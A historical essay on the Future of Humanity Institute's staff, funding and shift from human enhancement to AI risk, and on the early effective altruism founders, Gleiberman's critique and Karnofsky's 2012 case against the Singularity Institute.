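Savulescu knew Bostrom's interests because he shared them. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom discusses Savulescu among the academic ethicists, for the principle that parents should select the child likely to have the best life. He does not name Savulescu as a member of any transhumanist group. Savulescu's affiliations still need to be researched.

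Martin was an IT entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and lived on a private island in Bermuda. He had founded an institute for science and civilization in 2004, the year before his large gift, so his interest in the future did not come from Bostrom. IFTF, a forecasting institute in California, quotes him as saying he paid for a whole school at Oxford because he wanted leading thinkers to work on problems "which could threaten the future of humanity itself". Sandberg recalls that Martin saw this as a "make or break century", a view that suited FHI well.

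According to a story told at FHI, the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors, and Martin was "blown away" by his talk of existential risk and transhumanism. Ough reports the story cautiously. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point, and Martin died in 2013. Martin also produced a documentary featuring Bostrom, but Ough dates it to 2006, so it is not evidence that they knew each other before the gift.

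It has not been established that Martin had any transhumanist affiliation before 2005. The Lifeboat Foundation (2007), which gives an annual award to people who warn of future dangers, honoured him for the work of "his Future of Humanity Institute". The award came two years after his gift, so it can't explain why he gave.

Bostrom's academic career gave him access to the money, since a transhumanist organizer without an Oxford post would have had few dealings with the university's development office. What he proposed was unusual because of his transhumanist work, though the two careers overlapped. His academic reputation rested partly on papers about subjects transhumanists had discussed for years. By 2003 he had published in *Philosophical Quarterly* on whether people live in a computer simulation, and in *Utilitas* on what is lost by delaying technological progress.

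FHI received only a small part of Martin's money. Ough puts the whole gift at more than £70 million and the Lifeboat Foundation at $100 million, a smaller sum at the exchange rate of the time. According to Sandberg, the school Martin founded gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, roughly 2% of the gift on either figure. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says the school's direct funding ended in 2012. But Sandberg's count of FHI's income also includes £1.2 million that the school paid for a programme on future technology from 2012 to 2014.

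According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Most of the money therefore came from a university benefactor and an insurer, whereas the Singularity Institute's first known backer was a self-declared Extropian. Some of FHI's private donors may have been transhumanists, but several are unnamed.

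### Sandberg, Hanson and Drexler

Anders Sandberg is the clearest example of an old acquaintance who followed Bostrom into FHI. According to the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg*, he earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stockholm University, finishing in 2003. His thesis, a work of computational neuroscience, used artificial neural networks to model memory. He then produced a travelling exhibition about the brain.

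Bostrom remembers Sandberg, then a student in Sweden, as one of the more thoughtful regulars in the circle around the Extropians list in the mid-1990s. That makes Sandberg a regular poster on the scale used here. His grade would rise if a dated record showed that he also held office in a Swedish transhumanist group.

Sandberg interviewed at Oxford in July 2005. Ough reports that he explained some neuroscience to a panel of faculty staff and mentioned that he could design websites. He started in January 2006, and both he and Bostrom lodged with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Bostrom had known him for years and would have had good reason to want him. But FHI promised on its first web page to advertise its vacancies, and people outside the transhumanist movement assessed him, so knowing Bostrom was probably not enough by itself to get him the job.

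Robin Hanson worked in AI before the Extropians list existed. He studied physics at the University of California, Irvine, then physics and the philosophy of science at Chicago. In 1984 he moved to California, where he did AI research for Lockheed and NASA. There he met the people behind Project Xanadu, an early attempt to link documents by computer, and Eric Drexler, who showed him a draft of *Engines of Creation*. Hanson joined the Extropians list when it opened in 1991, along with many others from Xanadu.

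Hanson already knew about AI and nanotechnology, so the list can't have introduced him to either. He changed fields while he was a member, so it may have given him an audience for his economic ideas. He received a doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997, spent two years working on health policy at Berkeley and became an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University in 1999. FHI made him a research associate, not an employee, and he kept his job at George Mason.

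Drexler's documented tie is to the Foresight Institute. Ough also calls him an Extropian and "another early hire" in a book chapter, but only an engineer and futurist in the otherwise very similar magazine version. Sandberg says Drexler joined FHI in 2011, six years after it opened, so he was not an early recruit. Drexler's entry for the Extropians list remains "not searched".

When Drexler came to FHI, he had been known for 25 years for warning about a technology he also wanted to build. Many nanotechnologists had by then distanced themselves from his ideas, and the chemist Richard Smalley had argued that his molecular machines were impossible. At FHI he worked on molecular manufacturing and on how to reason about technologies that nobody has built yet. In his later work on AI, he criticized the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a single agent with goals. Bostrom's book had done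 much to spread that picture, so the two evidently disagreed about the central question despite their similar pasts.

### Staff without a documented tie

The other early researchers are less famous. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of human enhancement. Rafaela Hillerbrand joined that December to study decisions under risk and uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel joined the same month to work on theoretical ethics.

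| Name | Dates at FHI | Work there | Earlier transhumanist tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Roache | From 2006 | Ethics of enhancement | Not searched |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | December 2006 to October 2008 | Decisions under uncertainty | Not searched |
| Nicholas Shackel | From December 2006 | Theoretical ethics | Not searched |
| Eric Mandelbaum | June 2010 to July 2011 | Cognitive science and philosophy | Not searched |
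| Stuart Armstrong | From September 2011 | AI safety | Not searched |
| Daniel Dewey | From 2012 | AI safety | Not searched |
| Vincent Müller | From 2013, perhaps earlier | Philosophy of AI, conferences | Not searched |
| Carl Frey | From 2013 | Automation and employment | Not searched |
| Nick Beckstead | June 2013 to November 2014 | Long-term priorities | Not searched |
| Owain Evans | From 2015 | Learning human preferences | Not searched |

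The dates come from Rice's timeline, and two of them need care. Sandberg identifies both Evans and Müller at an FHI seminar in May 2012, well before their joining dates in the timeline. Attending a seminar does not make someone a member of staff, so the count, which ends in 2014, still excludes Evans. Müller is on the roster either way, but he may well have started before 2013, because he came to FHI through the programme on future technology, which began in 2011.

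Armstrong also worked with the institute before he joined it. His 2010 paper "Utility Indifference" is included in a list on Less Wrong, *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*. The paper proposed designing an AI to be indifferent to certain facts about the world, so that it would have no reason to interfere with them. The idea is technical, and people can accept it without having any view about living to 150 or uploading minds.

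Roache and Shackel were early contributors to Overcoming Bias, but FHI itself supported the blog, so this does not count as an earlier transhumanist tie. Roache's work on the ethics of enhancement is not evidence of membership in the transhumanist movement either, since someone can study the subject without favouring enhancement, as many people in philosophy departments did in the 2000s.

Most of the ten probably came by ordinary academic routes, since the university's rules favoured such candidates. But Sandberg also had an ordinary doctorate, unrelated to transhumanism. Without the Extropians archive and Bostrom's history, Sandberg would look much like the people in the table.

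### What the university let through

Oxford limited Bostrom's choice of staff. Sandberg recalls that faculty members from outside FHI sat on appointment panels and expected candidates to produce work that other academics could understand. It was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose main field was not philosophy. The university also made it hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant a postdoctoral post at an elite university. Sandberg thinks this was a mistake and says it practically blocked FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

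Bostrom, by contrast, told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work in areas that had no settled method. The faculty had more influence over hiring, but FHI's short contracts meant it could apply Bostrom's standard after the panel had applied its own, which gave him more influence over who stayed. Sandberg estimated that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired.

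These rules would almost certainly have kept Yudkowsky from getting a job at FHI, but he spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote a paper on the ethics of AI with Bostrom. James Hughes, the organizer of the World Transhumanist Association, also attended the conference. Staff lists don't include these contacts, because the university controlled hiring much more tightly than invitations and co-authorship.

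The rules also make it harder to compare FHI with the Singularity Institute. Many regulars on the Extropians list had no doctorate, so Bostrom could not have hired them. A low share of former transhumanists at FHI could mean that he looked elsewhere for talent or that Oxford turned his friends away. A researcher would need the list of applicants to tell which, and universities rarely publish those lists.

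Oxford influenced the choice of subjects as well as people. Sandberg writes that in the early years staff felt a strong need to produce "academically legible" papers and sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills. From November 2005 to July 2007, FHI reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg quotes someone inside the institute who blamed the scattered topics on a lack of unrestricted money, since staff had to "chase academic funding pots".

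The largest early project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI shared the Oxford part, on improving memory and thinking, with the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's funding adds up to 100% without ENHANCE, most likely because the Uehiro Centre held the grant, so it is unclear how much of FHI's budget the project covered. Sandberg's first contract, from 2006 to 2007, was at the Uehiro Centre, although he had a desk at FHI.

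### From enhancement to AI

Sandberg and Ough say that FHI started mainly with enhancement and turned to AI later. This is a fair summary of its research but not of its original plan. FHI's first web page listed four programmes, starting with global catastrophic risks. The second and third were about enhancement, and the fourth was about how technologies such as molecular manufacturing and AI would affect the human future. Three years later, FHI still described catastrophic risk as one of four linked programmes.

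Enhancement nevertheless took up much of the early work. Besides ENHANCE, FHI held a workshop in May 2007 on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail that the software works like the original. Transhumanists had long discussed this as a way to survive the death of the body. FHI issued three technical reports in 2008. The one on brain emulation was 130 pages long, and the two on catastrophic risks were 5 and 19 pages long.

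AI gradually became one of FHI's main subjects. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. FHI's work on cognitive enhancement had started to wind down by 2010. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically about AI and circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. It hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety, while a study group discussed the book as Bostrom wrote it.

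Sandberg gives two reasons why FHI dropped enhancement. Its researchers had come to think that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. Ough adds that AI research was reviving in the early 2010s. The revival probably contributed to the change, but Bostrom's chapter had started to outgrow his book before the revival was widely visible.

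FHI changed how it described its purpose before it changed its research. In October 2005 it planned to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". By October 2007 it had dropped the phrase about changing human beings, and a year later it promised only "excellent scholarship" on "big picture questions for humanity". The most transhumanist wording disappeared about three years before AI became the institute's main research subject, while staff were still publishing on enhancement. The institute may have wanted to sound more conventional, or it may just have written a vaguer slogan.

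FHI's early publications are a poor guide to what its staff would have chosen to study. The institute had a transhumanist director and spent much of its first five years on human enhancement, the central transhumanist aim, which seems to show continuity with transhumanism. But enhancement was also the subject for which Bostrom could most easily get academic support. Ethicists already debated it, the Uehiro Centre worked on it in the same building, and the EU was paying for research on it. Sandberg recalls that FHI delivered what ENHANCE required while protecting time for the questions its staff really cared about.

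The interest in AI also predated 2010. In the 1997 paper, Bostrom had estimated that enough computing power for a human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. AI was on the first web page and on the programme of the 2008 conference. Around 2010, FHI began to treat it as a core academic subject and to hire people for it.

Bostrom's 2003 paper in *Utilitas*, "Astronomical Waste", shows how someone could move from promoting technology to worrying about it without changing their goal. He reasoned that humanity could eventually use the resources of much of the universe to support an enormous number of good lives. Delaying technological development wastes some of those resources, but the universe will last so long that even a long delay loses only a small part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should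 care more about safety than speed.

In this argument, the danger matters so much because the future could be very large and very good. A critic can fairly call that a transhumanist reason for caution, and Sandberg wrote in 2024 that FHI's researchers were generally optimistic about the "wondrous and desirable posthumanities" that might follow if humanity survived. But a person can also want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today, and we can't tell from the personnel records which reason motivated Armstrong or Dewey.

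The evidence supports continuity in Bostrom's own thought from the late 1990s to *Superintelligence*. FHI's research programme did change, but mainly in how much emphasis it gave to subjects it had listed from the start. The staff marked a sharper break with transhumanism, since most of the people who did the AI work had no documented connection with the movement.

### The backward share in 2006 and 2014

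Five people worked at FHI at some point in 2006: Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache, Hillerbrand and Shackel. Two of them (40%) had a documented earlier tie to the Extropians list or the World Transhumanist Association. For most of the year, before Hillerbrand and Shackel arrived, the share was two of three (67%).

Sandberg's recollection of three salaried researchers besides the director is ambiguous. If he left himself out because the Uehiro Centre employed him, the three were Roache, Hillerbrand and Shackel, and the share is one of four (25%). Ough counts Sandberg among the three, which makes it two of four (50%). The first reading fits the dated staff records better, but Sandberg did FHI's work at an FHI desk, so the most useful figure includes him as a fifth person, making the share two of five (40%). In a group of four, regrading one person changes the share by 25 points, and a single old email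 from Roache could be enough to regrade her.

At least eleven people worked at FHI as director or researchers during 2014: Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler, Armstrong, Dewey, Müller, Frey, Beckstead, the philosopher Toby Ord, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Only Bostrom and Sandberg, two of the eleven (18%), had a documented tie to the same transhumanist bodies. Counting Drexler's tie to the Foresight Institute raises this to three of eleven (27%), and adding Hanson, an associate, makes it four of twelve (33%). A full list of associates might lower that last figure.

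Documented transhumanists made up two of FHI's five people in 2006 (40%) and two of its eleven in 2014 (18%). They were the same two men in both years, and their share fell because FHI hired other people. Of the other nine in 2014, only Drexler had a known tie to any of the older futurist organizations. Among the Singularity Institute's nine later recruits, also only one, Vassar, had a known tie.

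These shares are again minimums. Eight of the eleven people in 2014 are marked only "not searched". If three of them had posted to the Extropians list, the 2014 share would be five of eleven (45%) and there would be no apparent decline.

A head count also treats everyone equally, though some people stayed much longer than others. Hillerbrand left after less than two years, Mandelbaum after 13 months and Beckstead after about a year and a half. Bostrom and Sandberg were there from the first years until FHI closed in 2024. Former transhumanists were probably a minority of the staff by 2014, but they had been there longest, and one of them was the director.

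## The first effective altruist groups that took up AI

Two of FHI's eleven staff in 2014, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, had also helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some critics believe effective altruism was a transhumanist project from the start, and that its work for the world's poor served mainly to win respect and recruits. The founders' backgrounds only partly support this. Ord worked for Bostrom before starting his first group, but the founders of GiveWell came from finance, and one of them publicly advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute.

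### The founders and their donors

Ord studied computer science before philosophy and arrived in Oxford in 2003, the same year as Bostrom. In the acknowledgements of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord writes that he thinks Bostrom told him about the subject "the day we met". Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, reports in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that the two were working together by 2004, and that Ord was a researcher at FHI in 2007, when he thought of Giving What We Can. Ord launched it informally that year on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, and formally with William MacAskill in 2009. Bostrom helped to create its first logo.

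In "The Reversal Test", a 2006 paper on human enhancement, Bostrom and Ord asked people who object to raising human intelligence whether lowering it would also be bad. Anyone who answers yes is claiming that the present level is about right, and needs a reason for thinking so. Bostrom and Ord suspected that many objectors had no such reason and preferred things as they were. The paper defends a central transhumanist aim, but writing it did not make Ord a member of a transhumanist organization.

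MacAskill's interest began with Peter Singer. At 18 he read Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history of the movement. In the essay, which appeared sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*, Singer argued that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give up modest sums to save children abroad, because distance makes no moral difference.

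In 2011 MacAskill started 80,000 Hours with Benjamin Todd, another Oxford student. That October MacAskill asked colleagues for a better word than "do-gooder". More than a dozen people spent two months debating names for the movement and its parent organization, then chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" by vote from a list of 15. Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the organization in February 2012, though some accounts date it to 2011, when the debate over its name began.

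Beckstead was a philosophy student at Rutgers University, where he and two other students started the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010. By June of that year he had "a lot of questions about existential risks", as he wrote in a comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He was therefore interested in the subject three years before he joined FHI's staff.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had both worked at a hedge fund before they founded GiveWell in New York in 2007. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes their background and that of their main donors, the married couple Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. In September 2011, with the couple's support, GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, a project to look for promising causes that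 lacked the strong evidence it normally required. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and a separate organization in 2017. Peter Thiel's early investment in Facebook does not show that Moskovitz learned about AI risk from him.

| Name | Role and year | Training and earlier work | Earlier transhumanist tie | Grade | First documented contact with people working on AI risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
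| Toby Ord | Co-founder, Giving What We Can, 2009; Centre for Effective Altruism, 2012 | Computer science, philosophy; FHI by 2007 | None established; wrote with Bostrom | Not searched | Bostrom, 2003 | Gleiberman |
| William MacAskill | Co-founder, Giving What We Can, 2009; 80,000 Hours, 2011; Centre for Effective Altruism, 2012 | Philosophy | None established | Not searched | Ord, by 2009 | Gleiberman; Quillette |
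| Benjamin Todd | Co-founder, 80,000 Hours, 2011 | Oxford student, subject not searched | None established | Not searched | Not established | Gleiberman |
| Nick Beckstead | Co-founder, Centre for Effective Altruism, 2012 | Philosophy | None established | Not searched | Not established; asking about existential risk by June 2010 | GiveWell; Gleiberman |
| Michelle Hutchinson | Co-founder, Centre for Effective Altruism, 2012 | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Not established | Gleiberman |
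| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder, GiveWell, 2007 | Hedge fund | None established | Not searched | Michael Vassar, by June 2010 | GiveWell; Taillandier and colleagues |
| Elie Hassenfeld | Co-founder, GiveWell, 2007 | Hedge fund | None established | Not searched | Not established | Taillandier and colleagues |
| Rob Wiblin | Executive director, Centre for Effective Altruism, 2013 | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Not established | Gleiberman |
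| Pablo Stafforini | Research assistant, Centre for Effective Altruism (provisional, starting year not established) | Not searched | Founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association, 2003 | Officer | Not established | Gleiberman |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Donor, outside the count | Facebook | None established | Not searched | Not searched | Taillandier and colleagues |
| Cari Tuna | Donor, outside the count | Journalism | None established | Not searched | Not searched | Taillandier and colleagues |

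None of the seven founders has a documented earlier tie to the Extropians list, the Extropy Institute or the World Transhumanist Association. If we add Wiblin, Stafforini and Carl Shulman, who directed careers research at 80,000 Hours in early 2012, one of the ten (10%) has a documented tie. Like the earlier shares, this is a minimum, because nobody has searched the archives for the other nine. Including GiveWell's founders is debatable, since Open Philanthropy made AI a priority only after 2014. Without them, the share is one of eight (13%).

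Ord would also have a tie if earlier employment at FHI counted as one. He must have worked more closely with a leading transhumanist than most subscribers to the Extropians list did, but he has no grade above "not searched".

### Felicifia, Less Wrong and Oxford

The Felicifia forum brought together people who wanted to do as much good as possible but disagreed about how. Ord and Shulman both posted there in 2007, and Gleiberman considers Shulman's post almost identical to effective altruism's later programme on the long-term future. MacAskill wrote about his organizations on Felicifia and Less Wrong between 2010 and 2012, and Stafforini was on Felicifia by 2012. The name 80,000 Hours also came from a discussion there, after which the founders dropped their original choice, High Impact Careers. Felicifia has been defunct since 2014.

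Some ideas discussed on Felicifia had nothing to do with AI, such as "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Gleiberman traces the idea to a 1996 book by the philosopher Peter Unger, and credits a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik, a prominent member, with bringing it to Felicifia. Finding out how many Felicifia members came from the Extropians would require comparing the two sets of authors, which is hard because many people on Felicifia used pseudonyms.

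Karnofsky was reading Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias by June 2010. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that he was drawn to this community partly because many of its members, including Vassar, thought analytically about how to do the most good. That summer, he and Beckstead argued about existential risk in the blog's comments, long before they worked on the same causes.

Gleiberman places FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism in the same Oxford building, Trajan House, in 2022, together with the Global Priorities Institute, another research group at the university. That is eight years too late to show anything about the founders, and when FHI and the Centre first shared an office is not established. Staff lists are better evidence of early contact. Ord belonged to both organizations from 2012, and Beckstead joined FHI the next year. By September 2015 Beckstead was writing about dangerous technologies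 for GiveWell's blog, so by then one person had worked with FHI, the Centre and GiveWell.

### Gleiberman's two papers

Gleiberman published two papers in April 2023, both drawn from a longer study. For the discussion paper on "strategic ambiguity", she watched the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 documents and based the paper on 4,836 of them, including 849 from the Effective Altruism Forum, 242 from Less Wrong and 106 from Felicifia. The other three-quarters came from sources such as organizations' websites, personal blogs, tax forms and grant announcements.

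She concluded that the movement had always addressed two audiences. Newcomers and journalists heard about malaria nets, while committed members discussed AI and existential risk. Phrases such as "doing good" suited both. Newcomers took "impartiality" to mean caring about people in distant countries, and committed members took it to mean caring about people in the distant future. She thinks leaders used this shared vocabulary to move recruits gradually from global health to AI and existential risk.

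In the other paper, *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) makes the historical claim, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and writing that the movement's key intellectual architects were "all directly or peripherally involved" in transhumanism. The story begins with transhumanists trying to shed the Extropians' libertarian image. In 2002 James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association advised them to stress safety and fairness and to accept a role for government. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute was asking donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work, because age-related causes killed over 100,000 people a day.

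These appeals are her best evidence that an idea passed from transhumanism to effective altruism, since the Singularity Institute was comparing itself with other charities five years before GiveWell existed. But Singer had been writing about the duty to donate since 1972, and effective altruists could have taken the approach from him. Showing that it came from transhumanism requires finding someone who passed it on, and Jason Matheny is a good candidate. By 2006 he was arguing that donations to reduce existential risk were the most cost-effective way to save lives, and Ord says Matheny introduced him to the measures that health economists use to compare treatments. However, the measures Matheny is known to have passed to Ord came from public health, not transhumanism.

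Gleiberman also argues that warnings about AI help to promote it, which she calls "inoculation." In her account, transhumanists admit that a technology is dangerous, which protects them from the charge of naive optimism, and then present themselves as the people to build it safely. She cites Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and later set off a race to build larger models.

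The grant is a fair reason to ask whether safety funding sped up AI, but it came too late to show what anyone intended in 2009. The inoculation argument is also hard to test, because almost nothing a founder wrote could count against the argument if both enthusiasm for AI and fear of it are evidence of a transhumanist programme, with the fear serving as a disguise.

### "All directly or peripherally involved"

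The claim about the movement's architects is easier to check, because Gleiberman names seven people and cites dated evidence for each. Stafforini was directly involved, having founded a national chapter of the World Transhumanist Association. She calls him a "behind-the-scenes" architect, and he later helped MacAskill with the book *Doing Good Better*. Ord was at least "peripherally" involved, and his paper on enhancement would justify a stronger word. Wiblin blogged about transhumanist themes from 2009, two years before the movement chose the name "effective altruism". His blogging shows interest, but he may have written out of agreement, curiosity or doubt.

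The evidence for the other four concerns existential risk. Matheny was promoting Bostrom's work on it in 2006, and Shulman wrote his 2007 post. In 2011 Beckstead entered an extract from his unfinished doctoral thesis in an FHI essay competition, which he won. MacAskill had listed existential risk among the causes his organizations might support. The four count as involved in transhumanism only if working on existential risk is itself a transhumanist activity, which is the point in dispute. Merton's critics had the same problem with "Puritan", because changing the definition could reverse the result.

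"All" is also too strong. Gleiberman offers no earlier transhumanist tie for Todd, Hutchinson, Hassenfeld or Karnofsky, four of the seven founders she names. She cites a Felicifia user's 2011 post as evidence that existential risk and transhumanism were part of 80,000 Hours' mission from the start, but the organization's mission does not show what Todd had done before he joined MacAskill. She also introduces the seven as "just a few examples", so her list cannot show how many founders had no such tie.

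Her sample has a similar limitation. She began with search-engine results, followed links outwards, and gave priority to leaders' posts and to discussions of how to present the movement. This was a sensible way to find out what insiders said about publicity, but it would make publicity look like a larger part of their conversation than it was. She read 4,836 documents but does not report how many mention AI, or how many recommend keeping quiet about it.

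### Early interest and concealment

Gleiberman shows convincingly that effective altruists discussed existential risk from the beginning. By 1 May 2012, less than three months after the Centre for Effective Altruism launched, 80,000 Hours had a web page presenting FHI as a cause. MacAskill wrote that year that new effective altruists usually start with poverty or animal suffering, but often find arguments about existential risk convincing once they hear them. So journalists were wrong to treat AI as a new interest in 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill encouraged the mistake by saying, while promoting the book, that he had taken a long time to come round to the view. He may have meant that he approved of the cause for years before he put it first.

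Gleiberman's most important document on concealment is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia, which is better evidence of it than a page on a public website. A high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers always seemed to talk about "lives saved". A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, said this was right, and wrote, "Talk about lives saved with their public face". Utilitymonster added that committed members could hear about existential risk, and that the group could move resources there if an excellent opportunity arose. The user also estimated that 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were heavily interested in the subject.

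Gleiberman had good reason to take Utilitymonster's claim seriously, because Ord and MacAskill posted on the same forum and neither challenged it. The message shows that at least one leader favoured telling the public less than members, but not that the founders agreed on this as a policy. Utilitymonster was also explaining the tactic to a teenager on a public forum. The condition about an excellent opportunity suggests that this leader did not yet know of one.

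Beckstead fits the same pattern. In 2010 and 2011 he presented himself to the media as focused on poverty while writing about extinction in his academic work. He was speaking for a group whose pledge was to fight poverty in developing countries, so he had an ordinary reason to keep to that subject. Still, his listeners would not have learned what he was coming to think mattered most.

Later sources are blunter, but they are not good evidence about plans made between 2007 and 2012. In 2013 Yudkowsky described the rest of effective altruism as useful mainly for drawing people into "the actual plot", by which he meant existential risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, thought its supporters should be fairly quiet about it in public. Both men were influential, but neither founded any of these groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism's "funnel", a diagram of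 how newcomers become committed members, dates from 2018.

Effective altruists were divided over the practice. Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who donated only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were writing introductions full of examples about poverty. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was uneasy that the public material differed so much from what the leaders believed, and compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church. Another member took several years to accept the case for the long-term future but never felt "duped". Gleiberman quotes all three.

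One reply to the discussion paper from inside the movement accepts that the ambiguity exists but attributes it to the basic idea. Trying to do the most good with limited resources leads people to malaria nets if they assume nobody can influence the distant future, and to AI safety if they assume people can and that preventing extinction is the best way to do it. The reply also mentions that Gleiberman herself cites a guide warning local groups against giving a one-sided picture. This explains how both causes could grow under one name without a plan, but it doesn't account for the Felicifia message, in which someone deliberately recommended giving a one-sided picture.

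Unlike Gleiberman, Taillandier and colleagues attribute the change in priorities to a struggle between members with conflicting expectations. They drew partly on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that the leaders had moved towards existential risk and seemed out of touch with other members. An FHI researcher saw effective altruism as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". Some insiders therefore accept that the movement continues transhumanism, but the interviews give little support to the idea that it carried out a single plan.

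The poverty work was also real. GiveWell has directed over $1 billion to charities, according to Quillette, which criticizes the movement for abandoning a good purpose. The evidence supports the charge that some early leaders were selective about what they publicized, which could fairly have annoyed donors and recruits, but it does not establish that the founders created the poverty groups as cover for transhumanism.

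### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky is the hardest founder to fit into Gleiberman's account, because he spent years explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he thought the institute was a poor choice for donors.

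Beckstead replied with an analogy to voting. In some close American states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can still be worthwhile. Suppose a donor had the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction in risk would be 1 in a billion (1/10,000,000 × 1/100). With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of good donations could achieve this, but admitted that he could not show it. He also noted that the analogy is weakened by the fact that millions of people vote, while very few work on preventing extinction.

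Karnofsky objected to acting on a story with huge stakes when nobody had a sound basis for estimating its probability, a problem known as "Pascal's Mugging". He accepted small probabilities when he trusted the figure, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He was also bothered that the arguments for existential risk charities sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. Karnofsky took the danger seriously, but his criticism was close to the charge that a group would hold its belief regardless of the evidence.

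When Jaan Tallinn and Karnofsky discussed in 2011 what useful research might look like, Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky told the institute that year that he agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity. He doubted that its staff were the people to prevent this, because few people qualified to judge them had endorsed them.

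Karnofsky (2012) published his full critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, on Less Wrong on 11 May 2012. He thought a catastrophe would be more likely if people accepted the institute's arguments. He imagined a team that had designed an AI with supposedly friendly goals and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the proof that it was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the team switched the AI on. The team might have chosen the wrong goals, defined safety wrongly or given the AI a faulty picture of the world, and would discover the mistake only afterwards.

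Karnofsky preferred AI built as what he called a tool, rather than as an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could build a very capable AI as a tool and use it to study how to make agents safe. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

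Readers raised good objections in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A systems administrator described how a program that reliably answers a question soon gets permission to act on the answer, because checking every step is tedious. Another commenter argued that calling a machine a tool makes it sound safer without making the mathematics of safety much easier.

The institute conceded most of the criticism of its management. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. Luke Muehlhauser recalled that when he became director he phoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The famous names on the advisory board are therefore weak evidence that those people were involved in the institute's work.

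### How Karnofsky changed his view

Even in 2012 Karnofsky called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area" for donors and planned to investigate it further. By January 2014 he was definitely interested in large disasters but still disagreed with the institute about which ones mattered. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said that the right answer was to be interested in global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes disasters humanity would survive.

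Open Philanthropy revised its view of AI safety in 2015. Taillandier and colleagues report the reasons Karnofsky published the next year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, had persuaded him that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and some of the staff at the Singularity Institute, which had since been renamed. He believed he had misjudged the cause and hoped to recognize the next one faster. He had earlier advised donors to avoid the institute, but Open Philanthropy gave it $14 million between 2016 and 2023.

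In 2011 he had objected that few qualified people endorsed the institute, but he dropped this objection after deciding, by 2016, that nobody was clearly qualified. He may well have been right, since the technology did not exist yet. But Open Philanthropy's inquiry consisted largely of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already warned publicly about the risks, so Open Philanthropy was likely to hear more from worried people than from unworried ones.

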